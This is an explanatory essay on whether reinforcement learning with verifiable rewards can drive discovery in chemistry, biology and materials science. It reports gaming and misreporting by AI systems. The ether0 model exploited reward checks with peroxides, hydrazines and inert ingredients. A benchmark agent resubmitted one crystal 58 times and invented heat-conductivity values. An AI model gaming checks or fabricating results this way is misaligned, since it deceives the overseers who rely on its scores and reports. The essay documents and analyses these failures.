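# Can reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards extend to open-ended empirical science?

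## Learning from checkable answers, and the claim that science comes next

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and an algorithm changes the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Interest in RLVR grew rapidly with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained this way on mathematics and coding problems. Its successors now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

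Some AI researchers expect the same training to produce discoveries in the empirical sciences. Whether it can depends mostly on where the score would come from. For some problems, a program can compute the score, for example by running a simulation or predicting a molecule's properties. For others, somebody has to run an experiment and measure the result. A new theory may have no score at first, because other scientists need years to find out whether it is any good.

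### How the training works

The score an attempt receives is its reward, and whatever produces the reward is the verifier. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Whether a person would like the answer does not affect the reward, which separates RLVR from the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), repeats the following steps.

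1. The model writes a group of complete attempts at one problem. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters a little. Every word in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes likelier in that context, and every word in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

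Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. But it reinforces the whole attempt, so any detour in a correct attempt becomes more likely along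 with the good ideas.

If all 8 attempts fail, or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yet people would most like a model to learn the problems it always fails. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, partly solve this by scoring a wrong answer −1 and not subtracting the group's mean, so a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. But this signal doesn't show the model how to reach a right answer.

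### What a verifier has to be

Most of what a verifier needs follows from this loop, starting with the number of attempts it must score. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times with 8 attempts per problem each time, or about 1.2 million attempts in total. At one second per check, one machine would score them all in two weeks, and a hundred machines would take a few hours. If each check required a day-long laboratory synthesis, one instrument would need more than 3,000 years. So the verifier must be fast and cheap, or training must use far fewer attempts.

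The reward must also be accurate, and the model must not be able to exploit it. More data can average out random errors, but systematic errors are worse because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scores well, including tricks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For a piece for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on input from 18 people who build or use training tasks for AI companies. They consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Another described models that were supposed to fix a bug but instead looked up the fix in later versions of the same code.

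Finally, the untrained model has to satisfy the verifier occasionally, or every attempt in every group scores zero. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The success rate depends on the choice of problems as much as on the verifier, so builders want a smooth range of difficulty, including some tasks the model can learn only after mastering easier ones.

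Programming meets these demands well. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected result, usually within seconds. A program will almost never pass a good set of tests by luck. But tests miss some flaws. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass but only some reflect good engineering.

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, comes closer to the ideal. The author writes the proof as code and a computer checks every step, so a false proof does not pass unless the checker has a bug or the author has stated the wrong theorem. Lean also eases the problem of rare success, because a model can prove small intermediate results, called lemmas, and have each one conclusively checked long before it reaches the main theorem.

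Outside such formal settings, checking quickly gets harder, even for exam questions. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics answers in real exam problems were single numbers or expressions that a simple rule could check with relative ease. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. They replaced the rule with a second language model that compares each attempt with an expert's reference answer. Two different models agreed closely on these verdicts, and a small model trained on such scores beat much larger ones on questions from medicine, economics, chemistry and other fields. This extends the method to more subjects, but it still requires an expert to have written down the right answer beforehand, which nobody has done for research questions.

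### Mathematics as the test case

Two proofs released in autumn 2026 showed how much a strong model can achieve with a good verifier. In September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

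The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians normally need months to check a major proof. The organisations responsible for Lean announced the next day that this one had passed. Other mathematicians ran it independently with several checking programs and confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and exploits no loophole in the software.

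Yates, a mathematician, thinks people will remember this as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". If so, it becomes hard to argue that AI will fail at other sciences because the thinking is too difficult. The better argument concerns feedback, and Neuroskeptic (2026), a pseudonymous neuroscientist, makes it in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit soon, because getting the mathematics right is a large part of physics. Biology and the social sciences are held up by a need for data, almost never by a missing proof, and no data set gives the certainty of a Lean check.

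Lean may also have mattered more during the search for the proof than during the model's training. A model searching for a proof can try an approach, see it fail and try another without any change to its parameters. Anthropic has not published the full logs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from earlier reinforcement learning and how much from this trial and error. Either way, the result depended on instant, certain feedback, which laboratory scientists lack. An AI system in biology would lack it both during training and while working on a problem.

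Some critics deny that such proofs are much of an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that these do not. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann result that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The theorem still stands, but the complaint identifies something the reward leaves out. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether it explains anything, and scientists usually want both.

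### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Researchers have long disagreed about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve or only makes it more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. The difference matters a lot for science, because a discovery is by definition something the model has not seen.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt therefore has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Researchers treat pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k at large k as a rough measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

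Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR on this measure. They tested several open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

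Lucky guesses do not explain this. The team read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole curve. The team concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. They left open whether better exploration, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many steps, would change that.

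Later work has repeated the measurement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run on a 14-billion-parameter model where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the problems at risk are those the base model rarely solves, because training can leave the model unable to solve them at all.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion has held up less well. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@256 is a poor way to detect new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure and can only make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. When they compared results problem by problem, they found some problems that only the trained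 model could solve within 256 attempts, but more that only the base model could, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

The results of their improved training method suggest a more modest effect. Its pass@256 beats the base model's by 0.4 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, and ties on a third. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME competition, it gains 10 points, but that is only three of the year's 30 questions. The method mostly prevents losses in pass@256 rather than raising it. All these experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

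NVIDIA's ProRL, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, is often cited as a counterexample to Yue and colleagues' claim. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested the model and found evidence for both sides. ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on even more that the base model had solved. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL's success rate was 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the base model's rose from 4% to 40%.

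Cai and colleagues got much larger gains by having the model study a teacher's solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, the solutions covered about twenty problems at or just past the limit of what the model could solve. Of 538 problems that five base models had failed in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Studying a teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, though, so the gains are not due to reinforcement learning alone.

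The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities comes from experiments that control what the model knows beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which models first learned simple functions such as f and g separately, without seeing the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped them learn to combine the functions and carry the skill over to new settings. In a similar setting, however, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning brought no improvement on longer chains unless earlier training had included some two-part problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) suggests how both results could be true. In its controlled tests, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the tasks were slightly harder than those in the model's earlier training, but did not rise when the tasks were familiar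 or too far beyond that training.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. On grade-school mathematics, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it came directly after pretraining, but only pass@1 when the model had first imitated worked solutions. *KARL* (2026) tested the many-step interaction that Yue and colleagues had thought might help. After three rounds of training, a search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts is few, however, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

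So RLVR can teach a model new abilities, mainly new combinations of skills it already has, on problems just beyond its reach. No experiment here shows RLVR producing an ability far removed from the model's earlier training. If scientific discovery is mostly a matter of recombining known methods, combining existing skills may be enough.

Even on the pessimistic reading, this kind of training is more useful to science than it seems. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% cuts the expected number of attempts needed for a success from 20 to 2. That would matter a great deal to a chemist who must test every suggestion at the bench, though it may matter little to a mathematician using Lean, because the computer can reject the 19 failures with little computation. Periodic Labs, a company that applies this training to materials science, has also reported evidence that it improved its model's best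 answers.

### What the companies expect, and who doubts it

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health". Some AI chief executives go further and predict a century's worth of progress within a few years, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which links to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

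Kapoor and colleagues, writing in November 2026, accept that AI will transform society but doubt that timetable. They argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, an AI-designed drug would still have to go through clinical trials.

Models' abilities may also not carry over from tasks that a machine can check to open-ended ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, added open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on checkable tasks kept improving exponentially. Kapoor, commenting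 on the results, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Neither task is an experiment in natural science, so the evidence is indirect.

OpenAI's own figures show the same pattern, with one exception. The score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 83.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.6% with GPT-6 Astra. Scores rose less on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark (59.9% to 60.3%), and on GeneBench Pro (32.3% to 37.1%). Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a score that barely changes may reflect faulty questions or a weakness in one model. The exception is Terminal-Bench Science, where the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Its tasks are also scientific, but the agent does them entirely in software.

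## Scores computed without an experiment: ether0 and predicted materials

Chemistry also has tasks that a computer can score without a new experiment. A program can count the atoms in a proposed molecule, look up the recorded product of a reaction, or estimate how well a substance dissolves. These computed rewards come from an answer key, a simulation or a predictive model. They take so little computation that a model can train on millions of attempts, but they are only as accurate as the data and approximations behind them.

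### A chemistry model trained like a mathematics model

In June 2025 FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that aims to automate science, released ether0, a model that reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) describes how the team built it from Mistral-Small-24B, a general-purpose open model with 24 billion parameters. ether0 reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO).

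The training set held about 640,000 problems of 18 kinds. The team checked the answers in several ways.

| What the problem asks for | How the program checks the answer |
|---|---|
| A molecule with a given formula | Chemistry software counts the atoms |
| The main product of a reaction | The answer must match the recorded product exactly |
| The structure of a natural compound, given its formula and the organism it comes from | The answer must score at least 0.7 out of 1 for similarity to the real structure |
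| A more soluble version of a molecule | A predictive model estimates the solubility |
| A one-step synthesis of a molecule | A catalogue confirms that the ingredients are on sale, and a predictive model works out what they would produce |
| The molecule, from a list, that has a certain smell, toxicity or effect on the body | The choice must match a laboratory result |

The team calls the problems "experimentally-grounded" because chemists had already made the molecules in them. But when ether0 proposes a new, more soluble molecule, nobody has measured its solubility, so the reward is based on a prediction. For properties that no program predicts well, the team used multiple-choice questions instead. These made up only about 2.5% of the problems, and ether0 cannot earn a reward on them for proposing a new molecule, since every option is already in a database.

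Training had four stages.

1. The team trained Mistral to imitate 14,021 shortened samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. R1 solved under 1% of the problems in many categories, so the team kept its wrong answers too. The aim was to teach the form of an answer.
2. They made seven specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task or a few related ones.
3. They collected 186,010 solutions from the specialists' training runs and trained a single model to imitate them.
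4. They trained that model by reinforcement learning on all the tasks together, for four days on 384 graphics processors.

The last stage alone took about 1.3 million attempts. At times 90% of the groups in a batch were useless for learning because every attempt in a group scored the same. The team therefore drew part of each batch from a pool of problems on which the model had recently both succeeded and failed. On reaction prediction, the share of useful groups stayed above 40% with the pool but fell to nearly 20% without it.

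One *ether0* task bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. According to the release announcement (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), the model had no worked examples of this task and stayed at 0% accuracy for the first 100 training steps. Then it got a few answers right by chance and improved from there. Because answers could be scored without an experiment, the model could make enough attempts to reach its first success. A laboratory could seldom test that many.

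### What ether0 could and could not do

ether0 beat every rival on every kind of problem with an open answer. The rivals included general models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, models built for chemistry, and four people with graduate training in chemistry or chemical engineering. The human experts could use drawing software but no databases or web search, so the result says little about how ether0 compares with a chemist at work.

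The training also used data efficiently. On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test. When the team retrained it on their smaller data set, its accuracy stayed below 30%.

On multiple-choice questions, ether0 had no such lead. In one comparison it scored 50.1%, against 52.2% for o1, and it beat all the general models tested only when the prompt included an example. The gains were therefore largest where a program could score any answer the model invented, and smallest where the answer depended on a measured fact. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because there were far fewer multiple-choice problems, and because an open problem often has many right answers, so the model can explore without memorising one.

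The Molecular Transformer's score also matters because the same model was the verifier for the synthesis problems. It is probably more accurate on those, since the team built them from well-established reaction types. Still, whenever it is wrong, training rewards a synthesis that would fail or penalises one that would work. The paper describes no laboratory test of ether0's own designs.

ether0 also has narrow skills. Its makers do not expect it to handle inorganic chemistry, including crystals. It ignores the three-dimensional shape of molecules, does poorly on standard chemistry exams and struggles to recall the common names of compounds. Training on molecules alone also cost it Mistral's ability to hold a conversation.

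ether0's reasoning also deteriorated, because the reward covered only the answer and its format. The reasoning began to include made-up chemicals and foreign words. The team used a language model to filter out bad reasoning, including passages in Arabic script, but the next training run produced Cyrillic letters, so they added a filter for other alphabets.

### Closing the loopholes

Much of the work on ether0 went into stopping reward hacking. When asked for a molecule with a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, which contain two linked oxygens and are often unstable. To raise solubility, it added hydrazines, a reactive group with two linked nitrogens. Both tricks met the program's criteria, but few chemists would want the molecules. The team tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, but ether0 found ways around them.

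The fix that worked was to check each proposed molecule against a list of known parts. The team built the list by breaking up molecules that chemists had already made and storing their rings and small groups of atoms. A proposed molecule received no reward if it contained any ring or group missing from the list. The model then overused nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. The team removed answers containing nitro groups before the third stage of training and, in the last 50 steps of the fourth, gave a bonus for correct answers without nitro groups.

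Andrew White, one of the project's two leaders, described more loopholes on Latent Space's podcast *Automating Science* (2026). The synthesis problems required purchasable ingredients, and the model added nitrogen gas, which anyone can buy but which takes no part in the reaction. It also proposed trivial acid–base reactions that moved a single atom. White eventually built a huge catalogue of purchasable compounds, and the final rule required every ingredient to be in it.

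Such repairs can also rule out real molecules. The model kept stringing six nitrogen atoms together, and White told colleagues that such compounds were impossible. Then a paper in *Nature* reported that chemists had made one under extreme conditions. White calls the model's behavior "just reward hacking", not foresight, but the list of known parts would reject that molecule as well. The list blocks nonsense by blocking anything built from unfamiliar pieces, which is tolerable for designing drug-like molecules but a handicap for discovering new kinds of chemistry.

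FutureHouse's commercial spin-out, Edison Scientific, has not released a direct successor to ether0. Its *Models* page lists ether0 and two models from July 2026 that read drawings of molecules. According to *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026), staff developed the new image-reading system with Kosmos, the company's research agent. Edison uses NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning software for Kosmos.

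### Predictive models in place of cell experiments

Biologists have fewer exact rules to check answers against. A program can count the atoms in a molecule, but it cannot calculate from first principles what a cell will do when one of its genes is suppressed. In *rbio1* (2025), Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that funds biology research, tried using a predictive model as the verifier.

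Their model answers yes-or-no questions of one form: if scientists suppress gene A in a certain type of cell, will the activity of gene B change? The team started from a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and compared two kinds of reward. For the first, they looked up the answer in experimental data and gave 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. For the second, they used a small neural network that had learned from such experiments to predict the effect. The reward was then a probability,

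$$r_i = p(q, o_i \mid M), \qquad 0 \le r_i \le 1,$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_i$ the language model's attempt and $M$ the predictive network. Small extra rewards covered the format of the answer and whether it mentioned the genes.

Training on the network's predictions worked surprisingly well, though not as well as training on experimental results. The untrained model had an F1 of 0.231, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missing real effects or reporting false ones lowers the score. Training on predictions raised it to 0.669, and training on experimental results raised it to 0.750. Prompting the two trained models to reason step by step raised their scores to 0.714 and 0.786, respectively, both higher than the 0.695 of the previous best method.

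The gap narrowed when the experimental data were less complete. In tests where the team withheld all data on the cell type being tested, the two methods had about the same F1 score. Scores were also close with a fifth of the training data, at 0.588 for predictions and 0.578 for experiments, and a random mixture of the two reached 0.648. So predictions are most useful where measurements are scarce. Experiments are still needed, though, because the predictive network was trained on experimental data.

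A model trained this way can also learn the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that one gene affects another, training rewards the language model for making the same prediction.

GRPO can make this worse by removing the network's uncertainty from the training signal. Suppose the network gives an effect a probability of 55%, so "yes" earns 0.55 and "no" earns 0.45. If half the attempts answer "yes", the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each "yes" gets an advantage of +1 and each "no" gets −1. If the probability were 99%, the rewards would be 0.99 and 0.01 and the standard deviation would be 0.49, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Unless the extra rewards differ between attempts, training pushes equally hard toward "yes" in both cases.

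Istrate and colleagues' results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. The model trained on predictions reported an effect for 9.8% of the gene pairs that had none, compared with 6.1% for the model trained on experiments. A laboratory that followed up every reported effect would therefore test about 60% more false positives.

### What "stable" means for a crystal

For new materials, the usual computed reward is predicted stability. Researchers calculate it with density functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to approximate the energy of a material's electrons and atoms. DFT can also estimate other properties, and *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond et al., 2025) used DFT directly as a verifier for reinforcement learning.

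In CrystalGym, a program fills the empty sites of a crystal one atom at a time, and DFT then calculates a property of the result. One such property is the band gap, which largely determines how well a material conducts electricity. If the target is $\hat{p}$ and the calculated value is $p$, both in electronvolts, the reward is

$$r = e^{-(p-\hat{p})^2}.$$

A perfect match scores 1, an error of one electronvolt scores about 0.37, and a failed calculation incurs a penalty of 1. Because the calculations are slow, the team used only cubic crystals with four to eight atoms in the repeating unit. None of the learning algorithms they tested solved every task.

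A learned predictor is much faster than DFT, but it can be badly wrong. Govindarajan and colleagues cite earlier language models for which 50% of the generated crystals were stable according to a leading predictor, but only 11% according to DFT. On those figures, nearly four in five of the crystals that the predictor rated stable would be unstable according to DFT. DFT is itself an approximation, and White argued on Latent Space that real catalysts, with their impurities and internal boundaries, are too complicated for it.

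Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in November 2023, is the most famous use of predicted stability, but it did not involve reinforcement learning. Its neural networks picked out promising crystals, DFT calculated their energies, and the results were added to the networks' training data. GNoME counted a crystal as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition had a lower calculated energy. At absolute zero, breaking down into those compounds would not lower such a crystal's energy.

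This definition leaves out the effects of heat and how to make the crystal. It also excludes some durable materials. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because it turns into graphite so slowly.

By this test, GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. About 381,000 were still stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. DeepMind presented this as a nearly tenfold increase in the number of known stable crystals. It cited the 736 structures that other scientists had independently made as evidence that the predictions were realistic.

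Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 in the journal *Chemistry of Materials*. They welcomed the method but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements that hardly anyone could use. They also objected to the word "materials", which they would apply only to compounds that do something useful.

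Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper's claims and pointed to the hundreds of independently made compounds. The 736 matches partly answer the objection, because they suggest that the calculations often pick out crystals that can exist. But the chemists who made those compounds were not working from GNoME's predictions, and a match does not show that a compound is useful. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, did try to make predicted compounds, and its results were also disputed.

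### Five hundred materials and one plausible recipe

*Material Discovery Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark built by the startup Discovered Materials, requires AI agents to propose both a material and a way to make it. It tests models but does not train them. Seven models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers want so that they can stack processors and memory without overheating them.

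A successful candidate had to conduct heat well, have a low dielectric constant, be stiff enough, and be "dynamically stable", meaning its atoms return to their places after a small disturbance. Dynamic stability differs from GNoME's stability, since a dynamically stable crystal can still have more energy than competing materials. Calculations confirmed the candidates' properties, and the search produced more than 500 previously unknown materials across all the models. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four successful candidates per run.

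The recipes were far worse. Experts in depositing thin films wrote the marking criteria, and a language model that they had reviewed and calibrated applied them. It rated only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, as plausible. It found critical flaws in 81% of that model's recipes, 96% of Claude Opus 5's and all of Kimi K3's. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable route to the intended crystal structure. Nobody has tried them all in a laboratory, so the grader may have rejected some that would work. Discovered Materials was attempting the one plausible recipe when it published the results. Even so, a ratio of one in 500 suggests that a reward for calculated properties would teach a model little about making materials.

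The agents also exploited the checks. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal is a small unit repeated in every direction, and the model described the same crystal using larger and larger units, each containing more copies of the original. The novelty check compared only the units, so it accepted each version as new. In another run, the model made up heat-conductivity values for 15 submissions in a row, although it had been instructed to give measured values and told that the grader would recalculate them. If the benchmark had been a training environment, every accepted duplicate would have reinforced submitting duplicates.

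The best-known numerical evidence that AI-suggested materials lead to more patents and products can no longer be relied on. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents with an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

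## Scores measured in a laboratory: Periodic Labs and the A-Lab dispute

A computed reward is only as good as the simulation or predictive model behind it. Periodic Labs, a startup with a robotic laboratory in Menlo Park, California, is trying to avoid this limitation by making the materials and basing the reward on instrument measurements. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work on GNoME. One of their goals is to discover new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), Cubuk says that for solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough".

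Fedus says published experiments are not enough either, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers leave out details that affect the result, and researchers almost never publish failures, so the literature gives a model few examples of what doesn't work. Periodic wants its own measurements, including the failures, and a record of what each experiment was for. Its scientists wore cameras around the laboratory early on, but they disliked this, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

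### From powder to reward

Periodic's first laboratory makes solids from powders. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile for investors, says the founders chose this method because it is cheap, can make a large share of solid materials and requires little dexterity from a robot. The loop has four steps.

1. A robot mixes powders and heats them until they react.
2. An instrument fires X-rays at the product and records the pattern they make.
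3. The language model works out which crystalline substances, or phases, the sample contains.
4. A physics-based calculation called Rietveld refinement tests whether those phases explain the pattern.

The second step works because the atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. X-rays scattered from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law,

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta,$$

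where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the X-rays, $d$ the spacing between layers, $\theta$ the angle between the beam and the layers, and $n$ a whole number. Each crystal structure therefore gives its own set of peaks. But a sample often contains several phases, including leftover ingredients, and their peaks overlap.

Rietveld refinement starts from a proposed list of phases and calculates the pattern they should produce. It then adjusts the amounts of each phase, the dimensions of the crystals, the shapes of the peaks and the background to make this sum as small as possible:

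$$S = \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured intensity at one angle, $\hat{y}_i$ is the calculated intensity, and $w_i$ is a weight that gives precise measurements more influence. A small $S$ means the proposed phases fit the pattern well.

A good fit does not mean the phases are right, because two structures can produce nearly the same pattern and the many adjustable quantities can hide a mistake. Adding a phase can never worsen the best possible fit, since the calculation can set its amount to zero. A reward based on the fit alone would encourage a model to name too many phases, much as ether0 learned to add oxygen atoms in ways chemists did not want. The reward needs a penalty for extra phases, or some other evidence about what the sample contains.

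### Why Periodic began with the analysis

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2026, Rishabh Agarwal called this task "weakly verifiable" and gave two reasons for starting with it. First, expert crystallographers still do most phase identification by hand, so a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments would soon overwhelm them. Second, an answer can be checked against the measured pattern during training, while a new hypothesis has no such reference.

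Periodic trained its model on noisy measurements from its own instruments and used no synthetic data. Agarwal reported that the score rose with computing power along a curve much like those for mathematics and code. The model started from an older open model, but early in training it overtook Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models at the time. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model of about a trillion parameters trained on its laboratory data to interpret diffraction patterns. Periodic says that Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark the company built, but 机器之心 notes that only Periodic has reported this result.

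Agarwal's results also bear on whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. At the start of training, the best of several answers to each problem scored about 63%, and the average answer scored lower. During training, the average rose to about 63%, and the best answer also improved. Agarwal concluded that the model had learned to solve problems it previously could not. How strongly this counts against Yue and colleagues depends on the number of answers per problem. With only a handful, the best answer could have improved because the model more reliably solved problems it could already solve.

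So far Periodic's model has mostly been learning to interpret data, although the company describes nature as the model's training environment. Interpretation is cheaper to score than proposals for new materials. Once an instrument has recorded a pattern, a computer can score any number of attempts to interpret it, but each proposed material needs its own sample.

Suppose a laboratory can run 500 experiments a day, and a training run consists of 16,000 attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 patterns, the laboratory can supply all the patterns in two days. If every attempt proposes a different material, the experiments take 32 days. Even 16,000 attempts is a small run. At 500 experiments a day, Chen and colleagues' 1.2 million attempts would take more than six years.

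Periodic's results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can work on messy physical data, but weaker evidence that it would still work if the model chose the experiments. Agarwal called proposing hypotheses the "holy grail" and described a future reward that would depend on whether a proposed recipe produced an interesting material.

### The A-Lab's new compounds

An earlier dispute showed why identifying the product is harder than it looks. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Cubuk was a co-author, and some of the targets came from Google DeepMind's stability calculations. The system used machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret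 the diffraction patterns, but it did not train a language model by reinforcement learning.

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024). They found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predicted materials were ordered, meaning that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal. In the known versions, two or more elements shared the same positions at random.

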